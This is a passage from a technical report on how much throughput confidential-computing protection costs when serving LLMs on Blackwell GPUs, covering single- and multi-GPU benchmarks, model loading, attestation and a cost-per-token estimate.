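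In the table, CC mode reduces speed by 21.5% with overlap on and by 1.2% with overlap off. A reseller would leave overlap on without CC mode and turn it off with CC mode, so its speed would fall from 4,522 to 4,104, or 9.2%. To make up the difference, it would need about 10% more GPUs, or 27% more if it left overlap on, which is the default.

Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that, like the one for SGLang, moves the wait to a separate thread. With 512 requests in progress, it raised the speed in CC mode from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on the unprotected server. By these figures, the patch reached 92% of the unprotected speed and closed about half of the gap, although their abstract says it recovers up to 92% of the gap. On an H200, the same idea improved throughput by 6% to 7%.

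The B300 results come from single runs, which Yin and Wang couldn't repeat because they had returned the machine. Single runs are reliable enough to show a twofold difference but not a 1% difference.

### Whether the two Blackwell studies disagree

Both papers found that standard software loses a large share of its throughput because it is designed to run copies in the background, and that the loss nearly disappears when this overlap is turned off on both sides of the comparison. The remaining loss was about 2% on the B200 and 1% on the B300.

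Asad and Grunseid disagree with Yin and Wang about how much GPU commands contribute to the overhead. Asad and Grunseid call full CUDA graphs the single most effective setting, but Yin and Wang got slightly worse results with them than with vLLM's default. Yin and Wang also found that running the model without graphs slowed it equally with and without protection, and concluded that commands don't explain the gap between protected and unprotected performance.

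Their own measurements add to the conflict. With overlap off, CC mode added only 0.36 milliseconds to each step. If vLLM also submitted around 185 commands per step in that test, and each took 12 microseconds longer, CC mode should have added at least 2.2 milliseconds.

The most likely explanation is the difference in load. A CPU can send commands ahead of time, while the GPU is still busy with earlier ones. With 128 requests in progress, each step took more than 20 milliseconds, which gave even a slower CPU enough time to keep the GPU supplied. It couldn't keep up with eight requests, when each step took 4.5 milliseconds. If so, the formula above overstates the loss for large batches, and full graphs help mainly when batches are small. Neither group tested this directly. Running one model on one GPU with 8 and then 128 requests, with and without full graphs, could settle it.

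The two groups also report very different overheads for a small copy. Yin and Wang put the fixed set-up time at about 330 microseconds, while Asad and Grunseid measured 3 to 6 microseconds of encryption set-up. The larger figure can't apply to every copy, since 32-byte copies in Yin and Wang's paper took 40 microseconds. vLLM makes six small copies to the GPU at each step, so if CC mode adds 0.36 milliseconds to the whole step with overlap off, it adds at most about 60 microseconds per copy.

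With overlap on, those copies took 1,389 microseconds on average instead of 32. The extra time for six copies is about 8.1 milliseconds, close to the 8.7 milliseconds by which the step lengthened in that test. Yin and Wang found that reusing memory for these copies instead of allocating it each time didn't help, but changing the schedule did. The copies therefore probably spent most of the 1,389 microseconds waiting behind other transfers.

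After the patches, the B200 came within about 1% of its unprotected speed, while the patched B300 still lost 8% to 15%. This difference remains unexplained. The studies used different serving engines, models and loads, and the patches aren't identical.

Both groups have a commercial interest. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential inference and benefits from a headline figure of 1% to 3%, but they also report the unfavourable results and the settings that produced them. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and their results are considerably worse than the 95% to 99% of normal speed that Phala advertises in *Confidential LLMs*, though that figure is for the older H100 and H200.

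### Loading a model and restoring a cache

Some work depends much more on copying than decode does. Loading a model moves all its weights from the CPU to the GPU. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, into a B300 in CC mode with several loaders:

| Loader | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287 s |
| The default with eight threads | 57 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing fast loader | 36 s |
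| Their own, with eight CUDA contexts kept open | 20 s |
| The same, with the contexts opened in advance and closed in the background | 8.4 s |

They describe this as a 34-fold slowdown in loading. All five times come from CC mode, so the comparison shows how much a better loader helps, not how much protection slows loading. Encryption can't account for most of the 287 seconds, because the weights would cross the link in about six seconds even at the 11 GB per second of a single context. The default loader took almost exactly as long on the RTX Pro 6000, which also suggests that the software caused most of the delay.

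Opening and closing the eight contexts took 9.1 seconds, longer than the fastest load, so the fastest version does this outside the loading time.

The firm's 54 GB model would take about five seconds to cross the link in CC mode, compared with one second without it. If the loader also computes a weights digest, hashing takes far longer than either transfer. Loading time matters to a provider that starts extra servers when traffic grows or switches models during the day, but a customer whose model is already running won't notice it.

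A provider may also move the KV cache of a paused conversation to the CPU's memory and copy it back when the customer returns. In a test on a B300 with a small model and 1.1 GiB of cache per request, the first token arrived after 405 milliseconds with CC mode off and 935 milliseconds with it on. Turning off overlap scheduling reduced the CC-mode time to 413 milliseconds, because the large copy no longer competed with the scheduler's small ones.

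Moving less data also helps. By default, vLLM copied far more of the cache to the CPU than it ever brought back. Yin and Wang set it to copy out only blocks that had appeared at least twice. On the RTX Pro 6000, this cut the data copied out from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the wait for the first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

### Why published figures run from 1% to 40%

The overhead varies more with the version and settings of the serving software than with the choice of GPU. The B200 lost 39% in one test and less than 1% in another, depending on the patches and the model. The B300 lost 21.5% or 1.2%, depending on one option that applied to both sides of the comparison. An overhead percentage is therefore of little use without the software version and the overlap setting.

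The overhead also depends on how much work each step does. Small models, small batches and low precision all shorten the step, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of it. Schambach and colleagues found the same pattern in prefill, where CC mode increased the time to first token by 38.3% for a 32-token prompt but only 11.2% for a 1,024-token prompt. The largest slowdown in *The Serialized Bridge* occurred when handling one request at a time with speculative decoding, in which a small helper model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. This setup ran up to 2.42 times slower in CC mode, a 59% loss of speed.

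The percentage overhead is larger on faster GPUs. Yin and Wang ran the same model and workload on two Blackwell GPUs and lost about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, though the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM, so the comparison isn't perfect. The faster GPU finishes its arithmetic sooner but waits just as long for the link. In CC mode, overlap scheduling made no difference on the H200 but slowed the server on the B300.

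NVIDIA promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" for its newer Rubin generation, but none of these groups tested it. If Rubin is faster and the link isn't, software written for Blackwell may lose a larger share of its performance on Rubin. A standard called TDISP could remove much of the overhead by letting a GPU access a confidential VM's memory directly instead of through staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid write that TDISP hardware and drivers weren't yet available for their system.

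The measured overhead also depends on the measurement period. For Qwen3.6-27B, Yin and Wang report a loss of 13% over a whole test and 26% once the server had warmed up. The whole-test figure is lower because it includes start-up effects that reduced the difference.

### A fair paired measurement

A provider can avoid most of these ambiguities by testing its own service. The procedure below mainly follows Asad and Grunseid's, with additions to address problems in the other studies.

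1. Use one physical machine for both sides, with the same GPU, disk, weights and drivers, and change only TDX and CC mode. As on a CPU, the baseline should be the set-up that the provider would otherwise use.

2. Check that protection is really on, with a valid quote and GPU report, and that debug mode is off. Debug mode also slows the GPU.

3. Restart the machine before each run. Earlier programs can leave a protected GPU in a bad state, in which it appears fully busy but works slowly. Asad and Grunseid once measured a loss of 16% this way on a workload that really loses 2%.

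4. Write down the version of the serving engine, any patches, the overlap setting and the CUDA graph setting. Then find the fastest settings for each side separately. Report the loss with identical settings and the loss between the two best results, since these can be as far apart as 1.2% and 9.2%.

5. Give the KV cache the same size in gigabytes on both sides. Serving engines usually set it as a share of the free memory, which is slightly smaller in CC mode.

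6. Use real traffic, as in a CPU test, and raise the number of requests in progress until throughput stops growing on both sides, and record the point at which each one levels off.

7. Measure waiting times separately, at a request rate that both sides can handle. Otherwise the test measures the queue.

8. Let the server warm up before counting tokens, and time model loading on its own. Use ordinary clock time, because the usual GPU timers can return negative values in CC mode.

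9. Repeat each run at least five times and report the median and the spread. Single runs in the B200 study varied by about two percentage points, so a loss of 1% from one run on each side may be noise.

10. Divide the lost throughput by the unprotected throughput, and publish both speeds in tokens per second so that readers can check the percentage.

The firm's reseller should start by running Qwen3.8-27B on real contract clauses, at the request load of its busiest hour. This takes four sets of runs, with overlap scheduling on and then off, both with and without protection. If the protected server is faster with overlap scheduling off, the reseller's software probably lacks the copy thread, and a version that has it is worth trying before buying more GPUs.

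## Measuring the overhead on several GPUs and for the whole service

Qwen3.8-27B fits on one GPU, but many larger models don't. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.5-397B take up about 397 GB, but a B200 has only 183 GB of usable memory. The provider has to split such a model across several GPUs, which exchange data as they compute. A protected system also has to keep the host from reading that data.

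### How GPUs share a layer

With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer. Suppose one number in a layer's output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The GPU holding the weight 4 computes 8, and the GPU holding the weight 5 computes 15. They must add these results before either can continue. This exchange is called an all-reduce, and it usually happens twice per layer.

Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, in which each GPU stores some of the experts in full and receives the tokens routed to them. If each GPU also computes attention for its own share of the requests (data parallelism), attention needs no all-reduce.

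### From the H100 to Blackwell

The NVLink connections between H100s have no encryption circuits. NVIDIA's guide to multi-GPU protection says that in CC mode the GPUs' copy engines would have to encrypt all NVLink traffic, which adds delay. Chrapek and colleagues describe protected H100s as exchanging data through the host instead. Both routes are slow, so NVIDIA added Protected PCIe, the mode described earlier in which data crosses NVLink unencrypted. This mode requires the provider to give all the GPUs in the machine to one confidential VM. According to NVIDIA's release announcement, attestation in this mode also covers the four switches that connect the GPUs in an eight-GPU system.

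An emulation suggests why NVIDIA gave up encrypting traffic between GPUs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, had no driver that supported this between H100s, so they wrote their own encryption code for the GPUs. In a common form of all-reduce, the GPUs pass data around a ring, and each of n GPUs encrypts or decrypts 4(n − 1) times, which is 12 times with four GPUs and 28 with eight. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03. These results are for training, which exchanges far more data than inference, and NVIDIA's own code might be faster.

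Blackwell's NVLink encryption works at nearly full speed, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). Asad and Grunseid found that 16-bit training on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer with protection.

Several customers can also share a Blackwell machine. Yin and Wang divided a B300 system into partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, each for a separate confidential VM. Two GPUs in one VM exchanged data at 510 GB per second. When NVLink was off, the software fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 MB per second, so a provider should check that NVLink is in use. The customer's evidence doesn't cover the host software that sets up these partitions and programs the switches.

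### The price of a protected link

Asad and Grunseid measured the links between four B200s with and without protection:

| Test | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way copies by the copy engines | 9,170 to 9,292 GB/s | 8,070 to 8,278 GB/s | 11% to 12% less |
| One-way copies by the computing cores | 8,591 to 9,388 GB/s | 7,017 to 7,693 GB/s | 18% less |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 15.7% less |
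| All-to-all, used for sending tokens to experts | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 12.8% less |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The paper reports a loss of 10% for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but the bandwidths it lists give the higher losses shown here. The speeds in the top two rows are probably sums of separate tests between pairs of GPUs, since VentureBeat gives the NVLink capacity of a Blackwell GPU as 1.8 TB per second. This would not affect the percentages.

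Verma and Drean found that protection added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on eight B300s. It added 9 to 13 microseconds on eight H200s, which don't encrypt data sent over NVLink, so encryption is probably not the main cause of the longer delay. Verma and Drean attribute it to work NVIDIA's firmware does for each operation.

CC mode also stops Blackwell's switches from adding up the GPUs' results, which normally saves time. The switches handle only encrypted data in this mode, so the GPUs have to do the adding. On Hopper, the switches count as trusted and can still add up the results.

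Commands from the CPU get slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per command in an eight-GPU partition, about twice as long as on a single protected B200. Verma and Drean saw a similar increase on the B300 but not on Hopper, and couldn't explain it.

### Results on four and eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid's main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion per token. They ran it on a patched version of SGLang with 32 concurrent requests, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048 tokens. With tensor parallelism over four GPUs, protection reduced throughput by 1.5%. Over eight GPUs, it reduced throughput by 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. Each figure compares the median of five runs with protection to the median of five runs without it.

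The four GPUs also produced 94% as many tokens per second as the eight, so a provider with eight GPUs would do better to run two copies of this model. Two protected groups of four, each with 32 requests, should together produce about 4,840 tokens per second, while one protected group of eight with 64 requests produced 3,943.

The loss on eight GPUs depended heavily on the length of the answers. The right-hand column below shows how much longer the server took over 32 requests, calculated from the published speeds:

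| Answer length | Throughput lost | Time added per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% | 0.8 s |
| 512 | 10.1% | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 | 7.0% | 1.0 s |
| 2,048, single run | 1.1% | 0.3 s |
| 2,048, two sets of repeated runs | 2.8% and 3.6% | 0.7 s and 0.9 s |

The 1.1% figure is probably low by chance, and about 3% is a better figure for long answers. Apart from that run, protection added roughly the same amount of time regardless of answer length. This supports Asad and Grunseid's view that most of the overhead comes from prefill, which happens once per request, and very little from decode.

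They attribute the prefill overhead to encrypted all-reduce traffic, but this explanation is less certain. That traffic grows with prompt length, yet in another set of runs, the added time for 32 requests was 0.6 seconds with 512-token prompts and 0.5 seconds with 4,096-token prompts. A fixed delay of roughly 15 to 40 milliseconds per request would fit these results better. The delay might come from the slower commands, since 800 of them at 31 microseconds each take 25 milliseconds, but nobody has tested this.

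A translation is about as long as its source, so neither the 14% nor the 3% fits the firm's work. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each and 32 requests in progress, the overhead for MiniMax-M2.7 was 5.2% in one run and 7.0% in another. NVIDIA measured 6.3% for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 system with the same lengths and load. If the firm moved to a model of this size, a reasonable first guess for the overhead would be about 6%.

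NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test cases reached that level. The average was about 96%.

### Tensor parallelism and long prompts

Asad and Grunseid also compared two ways of dividing a model as prompts grew, with 32 requests in progress and answers of 256 tokens:

| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, attention split over pairs of GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, no tensor parallelism |
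|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% lost | 11.1% lost |
| 8k | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16k | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32k | 14.5% | 1.9% |

With tensor parallelism, the time added per 32 requests rose from 0.7 to 3.1 seconds as prompts grew from 4k to 32k tokens. Without it, the added time stayed between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds while the requests took longer to process, so the percentage overhead fell. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend expert and data parallelism for long prompts.

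The runs being compared differ in model and number of GPUs as well as parallelism, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each. The software settings also matter. These runs had overlap scheduling and some CUDA graphs switched off. With both on, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable loss on eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, 32k-token prompts and 2,048-token answers.

### Estimating the loss from the link

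A provider can estimate the effect of the slower link from the share of each step that its GPUs spend exchanging data. Let f be that share without protection, and let k be the factor by which protection lengthens the exchanges. Then

share of throughput lost = f(k − 1) / (1 + f(k − 1))

For all-reduce on the B200, k = 185 / 156 = 1.186. If the GPUs spend 20% of a step on all-reduce, protection lengthens the step by 0.20 × 0.186 = 3.7% and reduces throughput by 3.6%.

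| Share of the step spent exchanging data | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 15.7% |

The formula assumes that messages are large and that the GPUs can't do other work while sending them. Bandwidth alone can't explain the 14.4% loss with short answers, because by the formula, the GPUs would have had to spend 90% of their time on all-reduce to lose that much.

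For small messages, the fixed delay matters more than bandwidth. If a step has 100 small exchanges and each takes 10 microseconds longer, the step takes an extra millisecond. In Asad and Grunseid's test with a single request, an unprotected step took 5.8 milliseconds, so an extra millisecond would have reduced throughput by 15%, but they measured no loss. Their patched software seems to avoid most of this delay, perhaps because it records the exchanges in CUDA graphs.

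Unpatched software loses far more. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on B300s with standard vLLM:

| Requests in progress | Lost on four GPUs | Lost on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

The results of both studies suggest splitting a model over as few GPUs as it needs, and checking the software before attributing the overhead to the link. Verma and Drean report that protection added as little as 1% to the time between tokens with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, which already includes changes for CC mode.

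### Traffic between machines

Some services spread one model over several machines, or use one group of machines for prefill and another for decode. The prefill machines must send each customer's KV cache across the network. Network cards can normally read GPU memory directly, but CC mode blocks this, so the data travels from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and on to the other GPU. It is encrypted on both links between CPU and GPU.

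Chrapek and colleagues cite a transfer limit of 3 GB per second between protected H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. At those speeds, a 1.1 GiB KV cache, the size in Yin and Wang's restore test, would take about 0.4 seconds to move instead of 0.03. Encrypting the network connection can add up to 90% overhead, according to an earlier benchmark they also cite.

These speeds are for the connection, not a complete service. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, and Yin and Wang left it for later work. Until someone measures it, a provider should keep each copy of a model inside one machine.

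The TDISP standard could eventually remove the detour. The CPU and GPU must both support it, and Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. For traffic between machines, the network card must support TDISP too.

### A budget for the whole service

GPU benchmarks leave out much of what a provider pays for an attested service.

| Item | Best available figure | Measured? |
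|---|---|---|
| Inference on one tuned Blackwell GPU | Under 1% to about 10% of throughput | Yes, mostly by companies that sell protected inference |
| Inference on several Blackwell GPUs | 1% to 8% with patched software and answers of 1,000 tokens or more | Yes, by NVIDIA and one such company |
| Attested gateway | About 6 ms per short request | Yes, in a research prototype |
| New attestation evidence | 2.0 to 3.3 s | Yes, for one GPU |
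| Client's check of the evidence | 1.5 ms | Yes |
| Hashing the weights | About 1.8 s per GB | Yes, on one system |
| Complete start-up | Minutes for a large model | Only in parts |
| Traffic between machines | 3 GB/s instead of 40 | The connection, but not a complete service |
| Spare capacity | 15% to 25%, including the throughput loss | Recommendation based on one H100 |
| Less freedom to move load | Unknown | No |
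| Price of confidential machines | Depends on the cloud company | No |

**Evidence.** NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up that adds nothing to later requests. This is true only if clients accept evidence from start-up. In *OpenPcc*, each token expires after five minutes. If N requests share one, the average cost of obtaining and checking it, in milliseconds per request, is

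2,032 / N + 1.5

A customer who sends requests without a break, each with a 128-token answer, can make about 206 in five minutes, with an overhead of 11.4 milliseconds per request. At 1,000 requests per attestation token, the overhead falls to 3.6 milliseconds. A firm that sends one clause an hour waits the full two seconds, unless other customers' requests have kept an attestation token fresh at the gateway. The prototype had only one GPU, but an eight-GPU server also has to collect eight GPU reports.

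**The complete request path.** The prototype's end-to-end test compared a Llama-3 8B service with and without protection. Protection raised the median wait for the first token by 6.73% and slowed decoding by 3.78%. The wait increased most, by 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt. The service's ordinary software had a much larger effect. Even without protection, putting the gateway and its message handling in front of the model cut each customer's speed from 63 to 26 tokens per second with 64 long prompts at once.

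**Start-up.** A B300 host takes 10 to 20 seconds to activate a partition. The confidential VM then has to accept its memory and load the weights, which can take seconds or minutes depending on the loader. Hashing the weights can take longer than either step. At the speed PAL\*M achieved, hashing the 397 GB of Qwen3.5-397B would take about 12 minutes, though a provider could hash several parts at once or use a hash tree. These figures come from different machines, and none of the studies timed the whole sequence.

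**Spare capacity.** The reserve that Wang and colleagues recommend already makes up for slower inference, so a provider shouldn't budget for the slowdown separately. But a service whose new machines take longer to start needs more machines on standby for a sudden rise in traffic. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier H100 study in which switching models took longer with confidential computing on, which matters to a provider that serves many models from a few GPUs.

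Confidential computing limits how a provider can spread load across its GPUs. Encrypting a request to one server's key ties it to that server. GPU partitions come only in fixed sizes, so a model that needs three GPUs gets four. On H100 systems in Protected PCIe mode, one confidential VM takes the whole machine. The cost depends on how well the provider's models fit these sizes and how much its traffic varies.

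Chrapek and colleagues' cost comparison doesn't include the price difference between confidential and ordinary GPU machines, which a provider can look up for its own cloud. A provider that owns its machines pays no rental premium but may need newer hardware.

If o is the share of throughput lost, s the extra spare capacity and p the price difference, the cost per token rises by the factor

(1 + s)(1 + p) / (1 − o)

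Suppose the reseller offers the firm MiniMax-M2.7 and loses 6% of throughput. It keeps 25% spare capacity instead of 20% because its confidential machines start more slowly, so 1 + s = 1.25 / 1.20, or about 1.04. These machines also cost it 5% more. The factor is then 1.04 × 1.05 / 0.94 = 1.16, so each token costs 16% more. The 6% comes from benchmarks, but the spare capacity and price figures are invented, and together they account for more of the increase than the slower inference does. The reseller can look up the real price in a few minutes. It can replace the guess about spare capacity by timing how long a new confidential machine takes to answer its first attested request and how long an ordinary machine takes to answer its first request.
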